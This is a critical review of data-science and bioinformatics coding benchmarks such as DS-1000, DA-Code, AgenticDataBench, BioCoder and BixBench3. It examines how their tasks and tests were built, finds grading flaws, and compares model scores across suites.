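| PyTorch | 68 | 8 | 133 | 47.7% |
| NumPy | 220 | 50 | 138 | 46.5% |
| SciPy | 106 | 17 | 192 | 34.8% |
| pandas | 291 | 79 | 185 | 30.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 162 | 140 | 43.3% |

Codex-002 scored almost twice as high on DS-1000's Matplotlib tasks as on its pandas tasks, but this doesn't show that it knew Matplotlib that much better, because the tasks and grading differ. More than a quarter of the pandas tasks are deliberately harder rewrites, on which Codex-002 scored 17.7%. The Matplotlib tasks include no such rewrites and are one-sentence instructions, such as to plot a line and show blue dashed grid lines. Their grading is also more lenient, since a chart passes if it is identical to the reference image or has the features that the test checks.

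Task difficulty does not explain the whole difference. On the original, unaltered questions, Codex-002 scored 37% to 40% for pandas and 53% to 61% for NumPy. Pandas questions usually involve reshaping a table in several steps, and their solutions average 5.4 lines, the longest of any library.

### Whether DS-1000 showed a gap

Codex-002, the strongest model of 2022, had little or no gap between its data science score on DS-1000 and its general coding score on HumanEval. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a HumanEval score of 47.0%, measured after removing the examples from the prompts. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced an open code model of that name, gives 45.9%. The DS-1000 score was about 3 to 4 points lower in the format that shows the code after the gap, and 7 to 8 points lower in the format that doesn't. On DS-1000's original Stack Overflow questions, Codex-002 scored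 between 46.8% and 53.2%, similar to or higher than its HumanEval score.

Other models did much worse on DS-1000. The table uses the format that omits the code after the gap, because three of the six models have scores only in that format. Its scores come from *CodeT*, *StarCoder* and *DS-1000*, whose settings differ slightly.

| Model | HumanEval | DS-1000 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
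| Codex-002 | 47.0% | 39.2% | 7.8 |
| Codex-001 | 39.0% | 20.2% | 18.8 |
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 26.0% | 7.6 |
| Codex-Cushman | 33.5% | 18.1% | 15.4 |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4% | 23.8% | 6.6 |
| CodeGen-Mono (16B) | 29.3% | 11.7% | 17.6 |

These differences reflect more than knowledge of data science, since the DS-1000 prompts are six times as long as those in HumanEval and include deliberately hard tasks. But every model was given the same tests, so their ranking is still informative. StarCoder and Codex-Cushman were level on HumanEval, but StarCoder scored 7.9 points higher on DS-1000. Codex-001 ranked second on HumanEval and fourth on DS-1000, behind both StarCoder models.

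*StarCoder* also reports that HumanEval scores do not always predict DS-1000 scores, but its example is faulty. The text says CodeGen-Mono scores slightly higher on HumanEval than the StarCoder models and Codex-Cushman, but the paper's results table shows it scoring lower than all three. The conclusion still holds for the pairs above.

Gains on HumanEval also carried over only partly to DS-1000. One version of Magicoder, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 70.7% on HumanEval, against 51.9% for WizardCoder, which has 15 billion. Wei and colleagues found that this 18.8-point lead shrank to 8.3 points on DS-1000.

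### DSCodeBench and the dispute over prompts

In *DSCodeBench*, Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that DS-1000's solutions are too short to resemble real programs, that its few tests miss unusual cases, and that its questions are wordy, informal and inconsistent in layout. Their suite also has 1,000 tasks, but its solutions average 22.5 lines and each task has 200 tests. It covers the seven libraries in DS-1000 plus Seaborn (statistical charts), Keras (neural networks) and LightGBM (prediction from tables).

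Ouyang and colleagues took their reference solutions from GitHub, where they searched for lines of code from DS-1000 and popular Stack Overflow answers and found 807,198 candidates. A program turned each candidate into a function that could run by itself. They kept code that ran, came from a project with at least ten stars and called at least three library functions. A language model then wrote a script to generate test inputs for each function, and repaired the script if the function crashed on any of them. A language model also wrote the task description from the finished code. Four of the researchers checked and edited the final tasks by hand.

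One example is a loss function, a measure of error that guides the training of a neural network. The model being tested has to write code that scales two sets of vectors to the same length, compares every vector in one set with every vector in the other, divides the results by a "temperature" and applies a standard error formula. The reference solution also multiplies the answer by twice the temperature. A model would be unlikely to guess that step, so the task needs a precise description.

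GPT-4o, the best of ten models, solved 20.2% of DSCodeBench and 45.1% of DS-1000. Most of this difference comes from the tasks themselves, though stricter tests explain some of it, at most 9.5 points. GPT-4o's programs passed some but not all of the 200 tests on about 95 of DSCodeBench's 1,000 tasks, so its score would have been below 30% even if all of those had counted as correct.

The ranking of libraries also changed. Codex-002 did best on Matplotlib in DS-1000, but in DSCodeBench Matplotlib was GPT-4o's weakest library, at 7.3%, and PyTorch was its strongest, at 52.5%. DSCodeBench's Matplotlib tasks average 452 words, compared with 21 in DS-1000, and the chart must meet a threshold of similarity to the reference. A score for "data visualisation" therefore depends heavily on the suite's tasks and how it compares images.

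DSCodeBench's tests treat the GitHub code as correct, so a bug in that code becomes part of the expected answer. To make testing easier, Ouyang and colleagues removed code that raises errors or replaced it with a default result, although real programs need to handle bad input. The suite does not measure speed, so it accepts a slow loop that returns the right values, which many DS-1000 tasks would reject.

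Lai and colleagues argue that messy questions make a better test because they resemble what people write. Users paste in broken code and error messages, or mention a method that did not work. In one DS-1000 question, the user wanted to remove zeros and adjacent duplicates from a list, so that 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 becomes 1, 2, 1, 3. The user explained that NumPy's "unique" function would not work because it removes every repeated value and keeps the zero. Codex-002 used "unique" anyway. A tidy specification would probably not have mentioned the function, so it would not have tested whether the model read the question carefully.

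A separate problem is that DS-1000 asks the model to fill a gap between marked pieces of code, a request few users make. Ouyang and colleagues found that models often returned nothing or code that did not fit the gap. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters scored 0.5% on DS-1000, while the 14-billion version scored 32.3%. On DSCodeBench the two scored 7.4% and 10.0%, so DS-1000 understates the smaller model's data science ability.

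GPT-4o's 45.1% on DS-1000 is also suspiciously close to Codex-002's score two years earlier, although leading models had risen to about 90% on HumanEval in the meantime. Part of this apparent difference in progress may come from chat models handling DS-1000's fill-in-the-blank format badly. A suite could keep the users' own questions without the blanks.

### DA-Code and whole analyses

A data scientist often has to decide which files to use and what to calculate before writing any code. *DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 tasks that include these decisions. The tasks come with 5.7 files on average, some of them irrelevant, and the reference solutions average 85 lines. Of the 500 tasks, 100 cover cleaning and combining data, 100 cover machine learning, and 300 cover analysis, including statistics and charts.

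The model works as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. At each step it can run a system command, a Python program or an SQL database query. It receives the output or error message before taking its next step, and continues until it submits a result or runs out of time. Ten annotators collected data from real projects, mostly on GitHub and the data science site Kaggle, and usually rewrote the existing code instructions as more general goals.

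Huang and colleagues grade only the result. The relevant columns of a table must match the reference exactly, and so must a chart's data and settings. In machine learning tasks, which have no single right answer, the score depends on how well the agent's predictions do:

score = (result − baseline) / (best − baseline)

If the baseline accuracy is 0.60 and the best known result is 0.90, an agent that reaches 0.75 scores 0.5. Results below the baseline score 0, and results above the best known result score 1. The best model scored 30.5% overall when the suite came out.

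Some of the failures were due to the tasks rather than the agents. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) wanted to use DA-Code to study how well language models criticise agents' work, but found that some tasks left out necessary details. In one, an agent asked to summarise purchases by device and gender reported a mean price of 400.75, while the reference file had 400.7475035663338. The agent failed, although the task did not specify rounding. The instructions also asked for totals, averages and counts, whereas the reference file contains means, medians and standard deviations.

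Pisupati and colleagues kept only the two of six task types they judged most reliable, then dropped every task on which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts. This left 50 of the original suite's 152 tasks of these two types. The filter also removes valid tasks that are hard, so the share of DA-Code tasks with unfair grading is unknown, as is the highest score a perfect agent could reach.

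DA-Code scores also depend on the software around the model. *SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) presents an agent that writes several candidate solutions, has a language model compare them in pairs, and continues working on the best ones. On 100 randomly chosen DA-Code tasks, it scored 13 points higher on average than simpler methods, without access to the correct answers and using older models such as GPT-4o. Some of the low scores at DA-Code's release therefore came from the agents' methods rather than the models' knowledge.

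### AgenticDataBench and the latest scores

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) is the newest large suite, with 344 tasks from 15 fields, including finance, healthcare, energy and sports. On average, a task has 6.4 files, 493 megabytes of data and a 114-line reference solution. Real work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, supplied 102 of the tasks. A language model drafted the other 242 around public datasets, and experts revised them.

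To decide what AgenticDataBench should cover, Sun and colleagues had a language model break 6,510 Stack Overflow solutions into steps, such as handling missing data, and group the steps into 433 skills. They chose the business tasks one at a time, always taking the one that added the most new skills, and then had the language model write tasks for the remaining skills. AgenticDataBench covers all 433 skills, compared with 281 for the best earlier suite, but the comparison favours it because Sun and colleagues built it to cover that list.

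The grading allows some tolerance for numbers in tables, which should prevent failures over rounding like the one in DA-Code. It also gives partial credit on some tasks, so a score of 48% does not mean that the agent solved 48% of all tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested three models in four harnesses. The models were Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model. The harnesses were DA-Agent, from the DA-Code project; Smolagents, a general open-source tool; and Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. This Codex is different from the Codex models tested on DS-1000 in 2022.

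| Harness | Qwen3.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 47.1% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| DA-Agent | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Claude Code | 40.9% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| Codex | 39.9% | 48.8% | 31.6% |

Kimi-K2.5 had the best score (48.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the worst (31.6%), both in the Codex harness. Claude often stopped before producing a solution in Codex and finished only 88.1% of its runs. It scored between 46.1% and 46.7% in the other three harnesses. Claude ranks last of the three models in Codex but first in DA-Agent and Claude Code.

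Scores varied more between fields than between models. The best score was 74.0% for loan risk but 25.0% for real estate, a 49-point gap that a single data science score does not show. Real estate tasks require the agent to match data from several sources and calculate complicated measures.

None of these three models is among the strongest of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads several general benchmarks, came out four months after the tests, so the latest data science result, 48.8%, probably underestimates what current models can do. Comparisons between suites also need caution, because their scores at release come from models of different years.

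| Suite | Year | Tasks | Average solution | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 2022 | 1,000 | 3.6 lines | 43.3% |
| DA-Code | 2024 | 500 | 85 lines | 30.5% |
| DSCodeBench | 2025 | 1,000 | 22.5 lines | 20.2% |
| AgenticDataBench | 2026 | 344 | 113.6 lines | 48.8% |

### The commonest failures

In AgenticDataBench, mistakes in the analysis made up the largest share of failures. Agents made errors in checking data, summarising it and calculating statistics, and early errors often led to errors in later steps. Their weakest skills on average were aligning and merging data from different sources, building histograms and cleaning text. They did better at reading files and at general programming, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how common such code is in training data.

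Other failures came from the size or format of the data. Marketing tasks often have files of about a gigabyte, and agents ran out of time because they reloaded the whole file at every step. Smolagents did best in that field because it keeps data in memory between steps. In healthcare, agents often failed to read unusual file formats and could not fix their own errors. DA-Agent stops any step after a minute, which can interrupt the training of a prediction model, so its agents used simpler models.

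Sun and colleagues reran samples of the tasks that had hit a time or step limit, using higher limits, and scores barely improved. The agents mostly used the extra time to repeat steps that did not work.

AgenticDataBench's breakdown by skill is less certain than its scores, because a language model decided which step had caused each failure. Pisupati and colleagues tested this kind of judgment on DA-Code by having experienced data scientists check the errors that language models had flagged in agents' work. The data scientists fully agreed with the best model in 60% of cases, and in another 27% they found that it had identified the right step but explained the error badly. AgenticDataBench's diagnoses may be more accurate, because its model had a reference solution to compare with and the models in that test did not.

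## BioCoder

*BioCoder* (Tang, Qian et al., 2023) tests whether a model can write one missing function in a bioinformatics program. The functions come from programs that research groups published with their papers. The benchmark gives the model a description of each function, often with the surrounding code, and checks whether the model's version behaves like the original. The surrounding code makes many prompts very long, and changes to the prompt shifted GPT-4's score by more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

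### From 1,743 projects to 2,269 functions

Tang and colleagues started from a 2018 list of 1,743 bioinformatics projects on GitHub. They kept Python and Java, the two languages with the most bytes of code in these projects. Many biologists do their statistics in R, but it ranked sixth, probably because analysis scripts tend to be short.

BioCoder then used popularity, ratings and a manual review to cut the list to 28 projects. These include CellProfiler, which measures cells in microscope images, and CNVkit, which finds missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. The benchmark's functions therefore come from 28 projects, not the 1,700 often quoted.

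These projects contain more than 20,000 Python functions and 50,000 Java functions, which Tang and colleagues put through three filters. The first was a keyword search. They began with 14 terms, such as "genomics" and the names of common file formats, and collected 133,504 more from Wikipedia. They then used a program that estimates how close words are in meaning to pick the 290 closest to "bioinformatics". The search kept functions whose code and comments matched these words at least ten times.

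The final list of 290 words oddly includes "microeconomics", "philology" and "supercomputer" but omits FASTA, FASTQ, SAM, BAM and VCF, the five file formats among the starting terms. One of BioCoder's worked examples, the function "UnifyLevels", contains none of the 290 words, so the search must have counted matches in the surrounding code or made exceptions.

Tang and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 to remove any remaining functions that were not relevant to bioinformatics, and sorted the rest by hand. This left 1,026 Python functions and 1,243 Java functions. They added 253 exercises from Rosalind, a website that teaches bioinformatics through programming problems. GPT-3.5 also wrote the task descriptions and was one of the models tested. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that using it to select functions may have favoured ones that are easy for GPT models.

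To see how much of the field the 28 projects cover, Tang and colleagues ran a topic-finding method on the abstracts of papers that cite such software. It produced eight topics:

- cancer and epigenetics (changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence intact)
- proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) and microscopy
- variant calling, which finds differences between a sample and a reference genome
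- genetics and population analysis
- structure and molecular interaction
- web and graphical applications
- assembly and sequence analysis
- transcription and RNA sequencing

All eight labels appear among the 28 projects, but they describe the papers that cite a program rather than its functions. CellProfiler, for example, is labelled with cancer and epigenetics, but one of its tasks is to return a list of names for angle measurements. The Java tasks may be even narrower, since only one of the 28 project descriptions mentions Java.

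### The 460 tasks behind the scores

Tang and colleagues wrote tests for 460 public tasks: 157 in Python, 50 in Java and the 253 Rosalind exercises. They kept the larger collection private to limit overfitting and challenge later models. Its Python solutions average 43 lines, compared with 24 in the public set.

The published scores are based on the public tasks. In most prompt versions, each model's error counts total 4,140 programs, or 20 for each of the 157 Python and 50 Java tasks. In the one version without Java tasks, they total 3,140, or 20 for each Python task. One task is therefore worth 0.6 percentage points in Python and 2 in Java, so small differences between models mean little.

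### How fuzz testing works, and where it fails

One BioCoder task tested on random inputs is based on a CNVkit function called "unpipe_name". Some sequencing software labels a stretch of DNA with several gene names joined by a vertical bar, and the function reduces them to one. It should turn "BRAF|BRAF" into "BRAF", and "CGH|FOO|-" into "FOO", because "CGH" and "-" are meaningless labels. If two real names remain, it should keep the longer one.

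A person writes a short test program with gaps for random values. For this task, the program creates a random string, adds "|CGH" to the end, calls the function and prints the result. The harness fills the gap and runs the program once with the reference solution and once with the model's function. It repeats this with new strings, up to 1,000 times in all. The model's function fails if any output differs, or if it needs more than 60 seconds or 7 gigabytes of memory.

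The tests are easy to write because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. The paper's own examples suggest that random inputs can miss unusual cases that a person would have chosen, although Tang and colleagues argue that 1,000 inputs will very probably cover them. The gene-name test, for instance, never includes a duplicate or two real names unless the random string contains a vertical bar. Without one, a program that only deletes "|CGH" from the end would pass, though it would return "BRAF|BRAF" unchanged.

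Other tests have similar gaps. One function that shrinks shapes in an image handles two-dimensional and three-dimensional images differently, but its test supplies only two-dimensional ones, so two of the function's three branches never run. The test for the angle-name function varies only one integer, between 3 and 10, so its 1,000 runs contain at most eight different inputs.

Random inputs can also make a correct program fail the test. "UnifyLevels" merges two lists of breakpoints, the positions where the amount of DNA changes, and should drop any point in the second list that lies too close to one in the first. The reference solution goes through each list once and assumes that both are sorted, as positions along a chromosome normally would be, but the test supplies unsorted random numbers.

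Suppose the first list is 2 and 10, the second is 9 and 4, and the minimum distance is 3. The answer should be 2 and 10, because 9 and 4 are each too close to a point in the first list. The reference solution compares 9 with 2, finds it far enough away and moves on to 10. It never compares 4 with 2, so it returns 2, 4 and 10. A program that follows the description would almost certainly give a different output from the reference in at least one of 1,000 runs and fail.

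The random values can be whole numbers, decimals, strings, or true or false. The test writer can restrict a string to certain letters to produce random DNA, but random DNA lacks the structure of real genes. One genetics task calculates how many copies of a gene variant each person carries. Its test fills the probability table with unrelated random numbers and uses random strings as the names of the variants. In real data, each person's probabilities add up to about 1 and the variants are usually letters such as A or G, so the test would miss a mistake that affects only realistic data.

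Rosalind tasks use ten fixed test cases each instead of random inputs.

### Five versions of the prompt

Public BioCoder prompts average about 10,500 characters, compared with about 450 in HumanEval. Tang and colleagues wanted to know how the surrounding code affects a model, so they wrote five versions of each prompt:

- *Summary Only* has just the description and the function's first line.
- *Uncommented* adds the full context: imports, global variables, classes and short descriptions of the other functions in the file.
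- *Summary at Bottom* has the same content, but with a "#" before each line, which marks it as a comment that Python ignores.
- *Summary at Top* puts the description before the commented context, so that cutting off a long prompt removes context first.
- *Necessary Only* has the description and only the parts of the context that the function needs.

The table gives the share of single attempts that passed (pass@1). Java has no results for Summary at Bottom because the format does not work in that language.

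| Prompt version | StarCoder, Python | GPT-3.5, Python | GPT-4, Python | GPT-4, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary Only | 4.7% | 24.7% | 13.2% | 19.5% |
| Uncommented | 0.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| Summary at Bottom | 6.5% | 13.4% | 6.3% | – |
| Summary at Top | 3.7% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Necessary Only | 0.1% | 28.8% | 38.4% | 45.0% |

GPT-4's score rose from 10.7% to 38.4% in Python, and from 1.1% to 45.0% in Java, when the prompt contained only the necessary context instead of all of it. Less distraction is one likely reason, but unlike the full prompts, the Necessary Only prompts include the test program, which shows how the harness will call the function and what kind of data the function will receive. They also tell the model to return only valid, runnable code.

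StarCoder did worst on the same prompts, and 98% of the programs it wrote for them were not valid code. It was built to continue code rather than follow instructions, and these prompts consist largely of English instructions. Its score also depended heavily on comment marks. With the same content, it scored 6.5% when each line of context began with "#" and 0.3% when it didn't.

Scores also depend on how detailed the task description is. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% on the Python tasks with short descriptions and 38.6% with long ones. The long description of "UnifyLevels" explains the reference solution's loop step by step, and copying that loop is the surest way to pass the task's faulty test.

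Some of the GPT-4 figures cannot be right. For Java with Summary Only prompts, the results table gives a pass@10 of 29.6% and a pass@20 of 2.5%, but extra attempts cannot lower the chance that at least one succeeds. The journal version of *BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) repeats the entry. Some scores also disagree with the error counts. The Uncommented scores imply about 460 correct GPT-4 programs, but there are 15 in the error counts. The Summary Only scores imply about 610, compared with 411 in the error counts. GPT-4's scores and error counts agree closely for Summary at Top and Necessary Only prompts, so the large rise between those two versions still holds.

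### Whether the scores reflect knowledge of biology

Tang and colleagues conclude that successful models can handle long prompts with full context and know bioinformatics as well as general programming. Their results contradict part of the first conclusion. GPT-4 could read the long prompts but did much better on the trimmed ones, and scores in their charts fall sharply once prompts pass about 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

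The evidence for the second conclusion is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 50%, while the smaller models reached at most 25%. But several of the smaller models had a disadvantage unrelated to biology. InCoder, SantaCoder, InstructCodeT5+, CodeGen and CodeGen2 could process only 2,048 tokens, including 256 reserved for the answer. The median Python prompt has 2,194 tokens, so Tang and colleagues had to cut many prompts short.

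The error counts point the same way. Across all models, the harness tested 189,663 programs:

| Result | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 62.0% |
| Crashed while running | 29.2% |
| Ran but gave the wrong output | 4.6% |
| Passed | 4.2% |

Invalid syntax accounts for about 65% of the failures, and wrong output for less than 5%. InstructCodeT5+ wrote 19,700 programs, and all but 33 had invalid syntax, so its score of zero does not measure its knowledge of genes or proteins. Some failures were only a matter of presentation, as when a GPT model wrapped a function in English sentences, which Python cannot run. Crashes are harder to interpret, because they can come from misusing a biology library as well as from careless coding.

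About 44% of GPT-4's failed programs on Necessary Only prompts ran but gave the wrong output, 40% crashed and 16% had invalid syntax. Wrong output doesn't always mean the model lacked biology knowledge, because many task descriptions spell out the steps. One CellProfiler task tells the model to go through the layers of an image one by one and names the library function to apply to each, so a good programmer with no training in biology could follow it.

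The study also has no control group of general functions. GPT-4 could have beaten StarCoder because it knows more biology or because it is better at programming in general. Comparing their HumanEval scores can't distinguish these explanations because HumanEval's prompts are much shorter. A fair comparison would run the same models on the biology functions and on functions from ordinary software, with equally long context in the same five formats. If GPT-4's lead were larger on the biology functions, that would give some support to the claim about domain knowledge.

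The Rosalind exercises come closer to testing biology, and their prompts average only 564 tokens. GPT-4 solved 24.3% of them in one attempt and GPT-3.5 solved 23.7%, while StarCoder solved 0.5%, although it scored 33.6% on HumanEval. One exercise gives the share of people who carry two copies of a recessive gene variant and asks for the share who carry at least one. The prompt explains the principle, but the model has to derive the formula. If the variant makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene, the first share is q² and the second is 2q − q². When 25% of people have two copies, q is 0.5, so 75% have at least one.

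Even so, StarCoder's low score doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of biological knowledge. The exercises ask for a function that reads its input from a block of text and returns the answer in a set format, which is different from completing a Python function with clear arguments. Tang and colleagues also took some of the reference solutions from public GitHub projects, so the GPT models may have seen them in training.

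### Training StarCoder on bioinformatics code

Tang and colleagues also tested whether extra training (fine-tuning) could help a smaller model catch up. They fine-tuned StarCoder for 2,000 steps on BioCoder's training data. The table gives pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes.

| Tasks and prompt version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Summary Only | 27.2% | 39.6% |
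| Python, Uncommented | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Python, Summary at Top | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| Python, Necessary Only | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Java, Summary Only | 0% | 4.0% |
| Java, Necessary Only | 0% | 30.0% |
| Rosalind | 4.7% | 7.0% |

The abstract of *BioCoder* describes the gain as always more than 3 percentage points, but three rows of the table fall short of that, and the Java scores on the other two prompt versions stayed at zero. Gains on a single attempt were small. For example, the Python score with Summary Only prompts rose from 4.7% to 7.3%.

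The 30-point rise in Java probably has little to do with biology. Before fine-tuning, StarCoder answered at least one Java task with a Python function, which could not run. Tang and colleagues attribute the Java improvement to the similar structure of the training and test data. Fine-tuning may mostly have trained StarCoder to use the language and layout the benchmark requires.

### The memorisation test

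The 28 projects are public, so their code was probably in the models' training data. To test for memorisation, Tang and colleagues replaced function and argument names with placeholders such as "FUNCTION" and "VAR0", and ran GPT-3.5 again with short descriptions. Its pass@1 fell from 26.0% to 22.8% in Python and from 34.7% to 30.7% in Java. With 20 attempts, the Java score rose from 43.8% to 47.9%. Tang and colleagues conclude that memorisation plays a part but is not the main reason for GPT-3.5's results.

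The test is too weak to support either half of that conclusion. The placeholders also replaced ordinary words, so the gene-name description contains the phrase "the single gene VAR0", and a small drop could come from the clumsier English. The description still includes the name of the sequencing software and the rare variable "IGNORE_GENE_NAMES", so a model that had memorised CNVkit would easily recognise the function. Changing the meaning of each task, as Lai and colleagues did for DS-1000, would have been more revealing.

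### Later use and criticism

Researchers still use BioCoder, though often only part of it. *OpenHands* (2024), which presents an open platform for coding agents, includes the Python tasks among its software tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *POSEIDON*, left out problems that were ill-posed or needed a language their harness did not support. On the remaining 154 tasks, agents based on seven recent models scored between 67.5% and 80.5%:

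| Model | BioCoder score (154 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 70.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.5% |

Hy4-Preview comes from Tencent, where much of the POSEIDON team works. Its lead over GLM-5.2 amounts to 20 tasks.

These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 38.4% from 2023, because the newer models worked in a sandbox for up to 100 steps, where they could run their code, read the error messages and try again. This removes many of the syntax errors and crashes that dominated the 2023 results. *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a review, had predicted from those results that feedback on error messages would help. It also gives 60% as GPT-4's ceiling on BioCoder, but that is the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds on the 50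 Java tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained smaller models on tasks built from 7,110 scientific code projects, after removing projects that overlapped with the test sets. The BioCoder score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, rose from 57.1% to 67.5%. This is better evidence that training on scientific code helps than the StarCoder result, because the overlapping projects were removed. But the training examples were successful runs by a stronger agent, so Qwen may have learned better ways of working through tasks as well as more science.

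Some BioCoder tests, such as the one for "UnifyLevels", reject programs that do what the description asks, and nobody has published a count of how many do. The highest score an honest solver could reach is therefore unknown, as it is for SWE-bench Pro.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for biology, raises a different objection, that BioCoder tests narrow, fixed tasks whereas real research is open-ended. Tang and colleagues had already suggested a harder kind of task, in which a model identifies the cell types in a table of gene activity from individual cells and adapts its next steps to what it finds.

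## Bioinformatics suites that test whole analyses

BioCoder tests whether a function returns the right output. Biologists usually start with raw data files and a question about an organism, and answering it takes a chain of programs and many decisions. Since 2025, several suites have tested whether agents can carry out such analyses, as DA-Code and AgenticDataBench do in data science. On two of the newest, BixBench3 and OmicsBench, the best agents earn a little over half of the available credit when they work without feedback.

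### From a function to an analysis

Bioinformaticians rarely write their own alignment algorithms or statistical tests, because good programs for both already exist. The harder part is choosing a suitable program, giving it the right reference files and settings, and passing its output to the next program. A mistake early in the chain can change every later result without causing an error message, and tests of single functions cannot catch this.

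Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, turned a study of the roundworm *C. elegans* by Naim and colleagues into one such task. The agent receives raw sequencing data from normal worms and from two strains with different mutations in a gene called TCER-1, with three samples of each. For every sample there is one set of reads (short stretches of sequence) from messenger RNA, which shows how active each gene is, and one from small RNAs, short molecules that can silence genes. The agent has to:

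1. Use the sample sheet to match each set of reads to its group of worms.
2. Trim low-quality stretches from the messenger RNA reads, find where each read belongs in the worm genome, and count the reads for each gene.
3. Adjust the counts for differences in the amount of sequencing, and test which genes are more or less active in each mutant strain than in normal worms.
4. Count and test the small RNAs with a separate set of programs.
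5. List the genes and small RNAs that at least doubled or halved in both mutant strains, using a p-value below 0.05 after correction for the large number of tests.
6. Combine the two kinds of data to find genes that became more active as their small RNAs declined, and the reverse.

The agent must deliver 14 tables. The prompt specifies the programs, the cut-offs and the direction of every comparison, which is mutant divided by normal. An agent that divides normal by mutant produces complete, plausible tables in which every increase appears as a decrease.

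### BixBench and BioAgent Bench

BixBench (2025), from FutureHouse, has 205 questions about 61 research scenarios. The agent explores a scenario's files, runs an analysis and reports a result such as a number, a gene or a pathway. The benchmark compares the result with a reference answer, usually from an analyst's notebook. According to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, leading agents had about 17% to 21% accuracy when BixBench was released. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reports 22.9% accuracy for GPT-5.

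Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) now report 82.4% for their agent system, which runs on the model Kimi-K2.6, in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*. Much of the gain comes from the harness. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the system scored 79.0% with its full library of 78 "skills" (written procedures for jobs such as comparing gene activity between groups), 60.0% without the 48 bioinformatics skills, and 42.4% with no skills.

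The 82.4% probably overstates how well the system would do on new data, because Shao and colleagues studied BixBench's questions and reference answers closely to write the skills, and kept notes on conventions specific to the benchmark.

BixBench-Verified-50 is a subset of 50 questions. Experts checked them, rewrote ambiguous ones and corrected faulty answers. According to *Speak to a Protein* (2025), the agent Claude Code scored 65.3% on the subset with the model Claude Opus 4.6. With general scientific skills and no web access, GPT-5.4 reached 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 84%, so the subset leaves little room to distinguish stronger models.

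*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten complete pipelines, such as finding the DNA variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis or identifying the viruses in a dolphin sample. GPT-5.1 grades each run by estimating the share of required steps the agent completed, and gives more weight to completion than to accurate numbers. At release in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best freely downloadable model, GLM-4.7, reached 82.5%. This measure can no longer rank the strongest models, because newer ones cannot improve on 100%.

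Agents that finish a pipeline can still give different answers from one run to the next. Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on each of nine tasks and compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across the nine tasks was 0.48. (Fa and colleagues report 0.43, apparently because they count a tenth task, run only once, as zero.) On a task about muscle cells, the index was only 0.11.

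They also tampered with the inputs. GPT-5.2 missed corrupted data in three of ten tasks and used a decoy file in two. Padding the prompt with related but useless text lowered completion by 28 percentage points on average. That average is very uncertain, because they ran each test only once and the padded prompt raised completion by 75 points on one task.

### How BixBench3 grades an analysis

BixBench3 (August 2026) comes from Edison Scientific, whose staff include several of BixBench's creators. Its 20 tasks reproduce 20 published studies and cover 17 types of assay (laboratory methods that produce data). Tasks average 67 gigabytes of raw data. The agent works for up to 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors. It can download software and reference genomes, but a language model screens its other web requests and blocks access to the original paper and the study's processed data.

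Across the 20 tasks, agents must produce 138 artifacts, which are files such as tables of gene activity. Koch and colleagues compare each with the published version using one or more of four measures:

- *Rows and columns:* an F1 score, which falls if the agent leaves out expected entries or adds extra ones.
- *Numbers:* Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which compares the agent's values with the published ones.
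- *Labels:* an F1 score averaged over categories, such as types of cell.
- *Positions on the genome:* an F1 score that counts two regions as a match if they overlap enough.

For published values x and the agent's values y, the second measure is

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Suppose the published counts for three genes are 10, 20 and 30, and the agent reports 20, 40 and 60. The Pearson correlation is 1 because the two sets rise in proportion. CCC is 2 × 133.3 / (66.7 + 266.7 + 400), or about 0.36, because every reported value is double the published count.

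An artifact's score is the product of its measures, and it passes at 0.8 or above. A table with 0.95 for rows, 1.00 for columns and 0.90 for values scores 0.855 and passes. One with 0.92, 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.787 and fails, so several small differences can together make an artifact fail. A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass.

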